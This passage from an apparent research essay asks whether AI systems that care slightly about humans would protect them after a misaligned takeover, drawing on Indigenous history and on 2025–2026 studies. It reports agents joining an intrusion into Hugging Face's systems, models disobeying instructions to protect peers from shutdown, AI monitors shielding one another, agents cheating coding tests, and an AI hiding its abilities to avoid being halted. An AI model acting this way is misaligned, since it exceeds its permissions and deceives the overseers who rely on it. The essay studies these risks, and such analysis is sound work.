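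Soares also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars to give all fish what they wanted, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

Christiano answered that most people would ask the creatures first. If the creatures hated the plan, people would try something else, even without a complete theory of what was good for fish. Soares worried that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange shifted his view slightly, and he came to think there was at least one chance in a thousand that a misaligned AI would keep and alter people instead of killing them.

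Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller version of this reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There they argue that a mind's preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit its other tastes. They also imagine an AI that:

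- holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years
- counts nearly all animals as "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them
- puts copies of human brains in a simulated world, where the first to master it become dictators forever

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations. They do not expect an AI to care about people even this much.

The list shows that slight care could go badly wrong, but not how often it would. One could list as many ways for a doctor to harm a patient. An AI that had learned from human writing would also know that people do not want anyone to edit them. The outcome would depend on whether it treated their objection as a reason to stop.

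### A comparison with allotment

Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention allotment, so this comparison is an inference. The Friends of the Indian cared about Indians, but mostly about the farmers and citizens they hoped Indians would become, and much less about the tribes that existed. Pratt's wish to "save the man" by destroying the Indian in him is close to what Soares would do for the fish.

Christiano expected kind people to ask before they helped. But Senator Dawes, who thought Indians could not choose for themselves, had the consent clause removed from the allotment bill.

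Allotment also fits the claim that an agent interprets a weak preference in a way that suits its stronger ones. Congress passed over Thomas Bland's plan for tribal land titles and chose a form of help that left millions of acres for settlers. An AI that cared slightly about people but wanted Earth's matter and energy a great deal might likewise come to believe that people would be happiest as uploads.

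The comparison also partly supports Christiano. The tribes survived, which is the main thing he thought a little kindness might achieve. The reformers' errors came partly from the prejudices of their time, and an AI might judge people more accurately. But allotment ended after 47 years because its critics could collect evidence of the damage and Congress could change the law. People would need a similar way to make an AI change course, and they might not have one if only a trillionth of its preferences concerned them.

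### How likely is it?

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive would fail. This leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. It could fail if the AI were very impatient, or if rival AIs were racing to expand and none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also never get around to such a minor goal, just as human organizations rarely get around to theirs. Greenblatt does not think a small motive would prevent many deaths during the takeover itself if killing people made it easier to win.

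The 85% includes both the possibility that the AI would be kind and the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilization, would give it something in return for sparing people. One reader who accepted most of Greenblatt's framework put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would come from the AI's training at about 1%. Because two people can reach such different numbers by the same reasoning, the numbers reflect little more than their intuitions.

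In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin questions another part of the estimate, arguing that people would fight back, so an AI's factories and power plants are unlikely to kill them merely as a side effect. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If this is right, slight care is less likely to be enough than Greenblatt's main scenario suggests, because an AI would have to give up more to spare people who are fighting back than people who are only in the way.

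### Comfort without influence

Slight care might also leave people alive and comfortable but without any say in the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents this as a likely outcome if developers soon build AI that matches humans in general ability. People could have almost any quality of life that modest resources allow, but AIs would control nearly everything else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the economic version of this "relative disempowerment". People would keep a good deal of wealth, and might even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrank. This could happen without AI being either hostile or kind to people. Today companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to give people some of what they want. These reasons would weaken as AI took over the work.

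Kulveit and colleagues compare what could happen to human culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples' cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with elaborate new art, digital media and closer ties between tribes, but they have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture might also flourish while AIs produce and consume most of what matters to the wider world.

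The comparison is apt, but it describes peoples who had already lost nearly all their land and had survived long campaigns to destroy their cultures. Tribes in the United States have also regained some legal powers since the 1970s, which have probably helped. A people that depended entirely on an AI's goodwill would have no such powers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relative disempowerment might not last. AIs could bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

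### Sympathy and bargaining power

Sympathy was rarely the only thing in an Indigenous people's favor. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel asks why the Māori kept more of their land and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians, though both lost most of what they had. One reason Zabel gives is that Britain colonized New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when humanitarian feeling was strong and the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment.

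But the Māori also had guns, strong fortifications and rulers the British could negotiate with, and they were more useful as trading partners. Zabel concludes that a weaker people does better if it can show that conquest would bring heavy losses, is worth more as a partner than as a victim, and understands the stronger side's language and factions.

Zabel does not claim to be an expert, and the two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the humanitarians contributed. The humanitarians did influence the Treaty of Waitangi. But military strength did not keep Māori land safe either, since the colony confiscated land to punish those who fought.

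### Would property law protect people better?

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, proposes a way to secure people's property that "does not depend on mutual affection". Assadi argues that AIs should be able to own property and earn wages, so that they would have something to lose if the law broke down. Americans in other states could amend the Constitution and take all the property in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder whose property would be taken next. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if human labor had become worthless.

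An AI that is useful today might be obsolete tomorrow, so it would not want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Assadi admits that the argument fails if one AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to act alone, because it would have nobody to fear.

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, with an argument based on trade. In their model, humans and AIs each get 3,000 points if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

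A right that benefits one side at the other's expense is a fragile way to keep the peace. Suppose humans promise not to delete AIs but still make them work. For the promise to prevent conflict, the AIs must get a payoff of more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000. This is possible if the total to be divided is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Salib and Goldstein are discussing promises that humans make to AIs, but the same problem would arise if being kind to humans required an AI to give up something it wanted more.

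Trade is different because both sides gain from it. If each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties cared less about later gains, they would generally just need to trade more times, but this works only if they don't discount those gains too steeply. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less to them than the one before, the total could never pass 3,000, and attacking would still gain them more. The numbers are only illustrative, but an impatient AI would be dangerous here, as it is in Greenblatt's estimates.

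Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AIs were better at every task, since an AI might be so busy with its most valuable work that it paid people to do the rest. Yudkowsky answers that such trade can benefit both sides and still be worth less to one side than taking what the other lives on. He notes that Europeans could trade with Native Americans, but did not necessarily value their labor more than their land.

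The colonial record suggests that much depends on what the stronger side wants. Assadi points out that some Indian princes kept their estates throughout British rule. But Britain needed local rulers to help it collect taxes, while settlers in Georgia and Dakota wanted the land itself. As AIs came to need human work less, people's position would become more like the Cherokees' than the princes'.

Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokees irrational even from a selfish point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars more costly. Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, under which Indians would take up modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed. This is close to the reasoning behind allotment. But Georgia took the Cherokees' land even though they were already farming it and the Supreme Court had ruled against the state.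 Georgia's white landowners do not seem to have worried that they would be next. Taking property from a clearly marked group did not bring down the whole system, though Assadi's argument suggests it might.

While interviewing Assadi for *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan raised a related objection that AIs could distinguish owners who still do useful work from those who do not, and rob only the second group. Filan also worried that one theft would encourage others. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of starting to take people's property, the chance that at least one would start is about 39%. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

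Law did eventually protect some Indigenous rights, though it could take a very long time. The fishing treaties around Puget Sound were more than a century old when sympathetic lawyers helped the tribes win their case in 1974. The lawyers would have achieved much less without a treaty to enforce, but enforcing it also took people who cared enough to go to court.

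## Whether AI systems that care about humans could protect them among many others

Some AI systems could act as people's advocates among the rest, as the reformers did for Indigenous peoples, only if the systems differed from one another and those that cared about people had enough resources to spare for helping them.

### How much would AI systems differ?

A company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as its computers can handle. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Copies of one model start out with the same values, so if one copy does not care about people, probably none of them do. By contrast, a group of 10,000 white Georgians in 1830 would have included at least a few who opposed removal.

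Suppose training has a one-in-ten chance of producing a model that cares about people. If ten companies each train a model and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model cares. Running 10,000 copies of a single model leaves the chance at 10%. The real situation is probably somewhere in between, because a handful of companies train most of the widely used models on similar text with similar methods, so they would often make similar mistakes.

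Agents built on the same model can still act differently because they work from different instructions and notes. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives an example from 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Lo and Zhao's count, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The agents shared a message board. One noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it. Another called what it read on the board "clearly unethical" and declined, but its refusal did not stop the others.

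In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals would be no better for people than one. They concede that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might "strike a deal for us" that gives people a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near being able to do that, the point on which Soares and Christiano disagreed. Even if a tenth of AIs were good, those AIs might not be able to keep their tenth.

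### Leaving the cost to others

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, several AIs control all resources and no longer need anything from humans. Each AI values its own goal and, to some degree, human welfare. Each decides separately how much to give to humans and grows in proportion to what it keeps.

In this model, care for humans is a public good among the AIs. An AI that wants people to be well off gets what it wants whichever AI provides the resources, so it would rather another AI provided them. Mohseni shows that an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. Reform societies had a similar weakness, since Britons who wanted fair treatment for the Māori could leave others to fund the Aborigines' Protection Society. Most of the society's subscribers stopped subscribing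 within two years.

An example with two AIs shows where this leads. Suppose AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands, so that people need a third of the total to live as well as they did before. Their welfare from a share *X* is 1 − e^(−3*X*). An AI that puts weight *a* on human welfare and 1 − *a* on its own goal would like people to have the share

*X* = ⅓ × ln(3*a* / (1 − *a*))

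if each unit of resources adds one unit to its own goal. Let AI A have a weight of 0.55 and AI B a weight of 0.40, and let each start with half the resources.

1. By the formula, A would like people to have 43% of the total and B would like them to have 23%.
2. A gives people 43%, which is most of its half, and keeps 7%. People already have more than B wants for them, so B gives nothing and keeps 50%.
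3. B therefore adds about seven times as much to its resources as A does. By the time B has twice as much as A, A holds only a third of the total. It gives all of this away, which is just enough for people.
4. B continues to grow, and people fall below their old standard of living. When A's share drops below 23%, B begins to make up the difference. People's welfare settles at 0.50, compared with 0.63 before AI.

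People end up with what B would have given them on its own. A cares enough to keep them better off than before, but helping them uses up the resources it needs to continue.

If both AIs had a weight of 0.55, they could give up equal amounts to protect people, and neither would outgrow the other. So in this model people would be safer with copies of one AI that cared enough than with a mixed population in which only some did. A single AI would need a weight of about 0.48 to keep people above their old standard. If each unit of resources were worth a hundred times as much to the AI's own goal, the AI would need a weight of about 0.99. These numbers depend on how one measures the two kinds of value. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AIs always have more use for extra resources, but a much lower weight would be enough for an AI whose goal could be satisfied.

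The model leaves out agreements among the AIs. People pay taxes for courts and roads partly because everyone else has to. A could offer B a similar arrangement, or punish B for giving nothing.

### Punishing AIs that do not care

Mohseni also calculates how much punishment would make uncaring AIs die out. Suppose caring AIs give people a third of their resources and uncaring ones give nothing. Monitors catch 80% of the uncaring AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch. An uncaring AI then expects to lose 40% of its resources, which is more than the third it saves by giving nothing, so uncaring AIs die out.

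This changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Uncaring monitors do not report anyone, so as uncaring AIs become more common, a smaller share of them gets caught. With these numbers, they take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends taking monitors from outside the population. For now, people can also punish a model themselves, since its developer can retire it and its customers can stop using it.

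Chassang tested enforcement among AIs using agents that ran on one of OpenAI's language models. A hundred farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, had to trade to make beer. Each agent decided what to plant, whether to trade with the partner it met, and how much of its beer to give to humans. It invested the rest in expansion. In every round 40 farms died, and the farms that had invested most were the most likely to replace them. Each agent followed a short written constitution, which its trading partners could read. It revised this constitution after every round, with a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the principles from scratch.

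Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

- Altruists gave humans at least half their beer and traded with anyone.
- Enforcers gave the same, but refused to trade with farms that did not promise humans at least 40%.
- Strict enforcers also refused farms that were not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic enforcers gave half when their partner shared with humans and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading rules only if farms had given more than 40% on average in the previous round.

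| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the loss of care but did not stop it. In the last twenty rounds, humans received only about 6% under each of the first three constitutions. Pragmatic enforcers did better throughout, but their giving declined too. Few agents became openly selfish. Most kept some language about humans, but their rules weakened or were replaced by notes on which seeds grew best.

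Strict enforcement also wasted beer, because farms turned down productive trades. It left humans with hardly any more beer than ordinary enforcement did.

Chassang's theory explains why strict enforcers are vulnerable. Suppose they give away half their beer and trade only with one another, and that a third of all farms are selfish. An enforcer finds a partner two-thirds of the time and keeps half the beer, so on average it invests a third of what it could make. A selfish farm finds a willing partner only a third of the time but keeps everything, so it also invests a third. With any more selfish farms, the enforcers fall behind. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this by giving less and trading more freely when they are outnumbered. They survive better, but they help people least when the fewest farms are willing to help.

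The experiment probably exaggerates how fast care would disappear. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to save money, and asked agents to record what helped them produce more when making revisions. In other ways the setup made enforcement easier, because enforcers could read their partners' principles and put pressure on them by refusing to trade. If a few AIs came to produce everything themselves, refusing to trade with them would achieve nothing.

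### Making care pay

Lo and Zhao look for conditions under which an AI would benefit from helping people. In their model, families of AI systems compete for resources, and all the copies in a family can fail together, for example because of a shared flaw or a power shortage. People can then restore them. If people prefer to restore the AIs that helped them, helping gives a family some insurance against such failures.

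Gratitude toward AIs in general would not be enough to sustain the helpful ones. If helpful AIs made society richer, and society then supported all AIs alike, the unhelpful ones would receive the same support without giving up anything to help. Lo and Zhao prove that natural selection favors giving no help at all in such cases.

Even well-targeted rewards may produce only a little help. Suppose a family of AIs fails in 2% of its generations (each a cycle of training and use), and helping takes a tenth of an AI's resources. If people always recognize the helpful AIs and the AIs cannot recover alone, selection favors AIs that help 20% of the time. Once the AIs' own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can offer each of them, selection favors AIs that don't help at all.

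Growth in the number of AIs can end their incentive to help humans, even without new technology. People can do only so much restoration, so each AI's share shrinks as the number of AIs grows. If the AIs' own capacity starts at 5% of the human help available to each of them, a fourfold increase in their numbers is enough to end the incentive. If the AIs can keep growing without human help, the incentive is permanently lost. If they cannot, failures eventually reduce their numbers, human help becomes valuable again, and the AIs may resume helping humans.

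Developers now choose which models to train and run, so they could deliberately favor helpful ones. Lo and Zhao find that this works only while people keep that control, and that heavy penalties combined with imperfect checks can favor AIs that merely appear helpful. Checking is also a public good, because people who do none of it still benefit.

### Competition for users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, reach a more hopeful result about people who can still choose which AI to use. In one of their examples, a doctor can consult several AI systems, each biased toward one drug company's products. None of them is trustworthy, but the biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's goal. The doctor tests them all and picks the best.

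Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system. If the best system on offer were clearly worse than that, any provider could attract the doctor by offering a perfect one. Since the providers' interests average out to the doctor's, this would benefit them on average, so at least one provider would gain from doing so. The market therefore cannot settle on anything much worse than a perfect system. If the average differs from the doctor's interests by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale, the doctor loses at most 10 points.

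To test whether a mix of models can match a person's values, the researchers had 100 versions of a model rate 1,000 moral situations. The best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single version, but the "human" ratings came from another prompt to the same model, which explains some of the agreement. On film ratings from real people, the best mix cut the error by more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the improvement depended on the weights.

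The result fails if all the AIs are biased in the same direction. If every one of them wanted the land that people live on, any mix of their interests would include that wish. Rival interests did sometimes help Indigenous peoples, as when cattlemen who stood to lose their leases helped pay for Lone Wolf's lawsuit. The proof also applies only when someone else makes the final choice, as the doctor does in the example, so it does not cover AIs that act without waiting to be chosen.

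### What present models do

Few experiments have made models choose between a person's interests and another AI's. In the closest, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them share out points. The agents favored their own group, even though the groups were arbitrary. When the researchers told them that the other group was human, the favoritism disappeared, though an AI loses nothing by giving up points in a game. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that applies only when they believe they are dealing with people.

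*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares how ten models ranked values in difficult situations. The models ranked justice and privacy higher when their actions affected humans, and truthfulness and creativity higher when their actions affected other AIs. So models distinguish between people and AIs, but these rankings do not show which they would side with.

Models also show something like sympathy for one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another AI from being shut down. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put five models in situations where another AI was struggling or being insulted. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern overall. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own families better than other models, while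 Grok treated other Groks worse.

Such sympathy could work against people, because developers often use one AI to watch another. An AI that sympathized with the one it was watching might not report it. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown this link in current models. But they cite METR, an independent research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Settlers expected similar loyalty from one another, and in 1930s Australia Aubrey Abbott accused the reformers of forgetting their own people's needs.

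Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how agents respond to a misbehaving teammate. They gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating. A fourth, scripted teammate announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. The agents cheated 63% of the time with a silent teammate, 66% with a cheating one and 56% with an honest one. One well-behaved agent can therefore influence others a little, but only in models that cheat sometimes but not always.

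An AI that cared about people could also tell them when other AIs misbehaved. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing even when this breaks a duty of secrecy. Chassang likewise suggests training agents to notice misbehavior in other agents, preserve the evidence and explain it to people. But reporting a teammate that cheated on a coding test is easier than opposing a large group of AIs that is taking something from people.

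Tests like these can show how often a model does something and what changes its behavior, but they show much less about why. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model that protects other AIs in an experiment may only be avoiding anything that resembles harm, and the same could be true of one that treats people fairly. Results can also depend on how the question is posed. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, then showed them how well each had performed and had them choose between the two. The two methods gave conflicting results.

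A capable AI might also behave differently because it knows people are testing it. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities is easy enough, an AI that wants to keep running will hide them whether or not it cares about people. People who caught an AI doing this therefore could not infer whether it cared about them.
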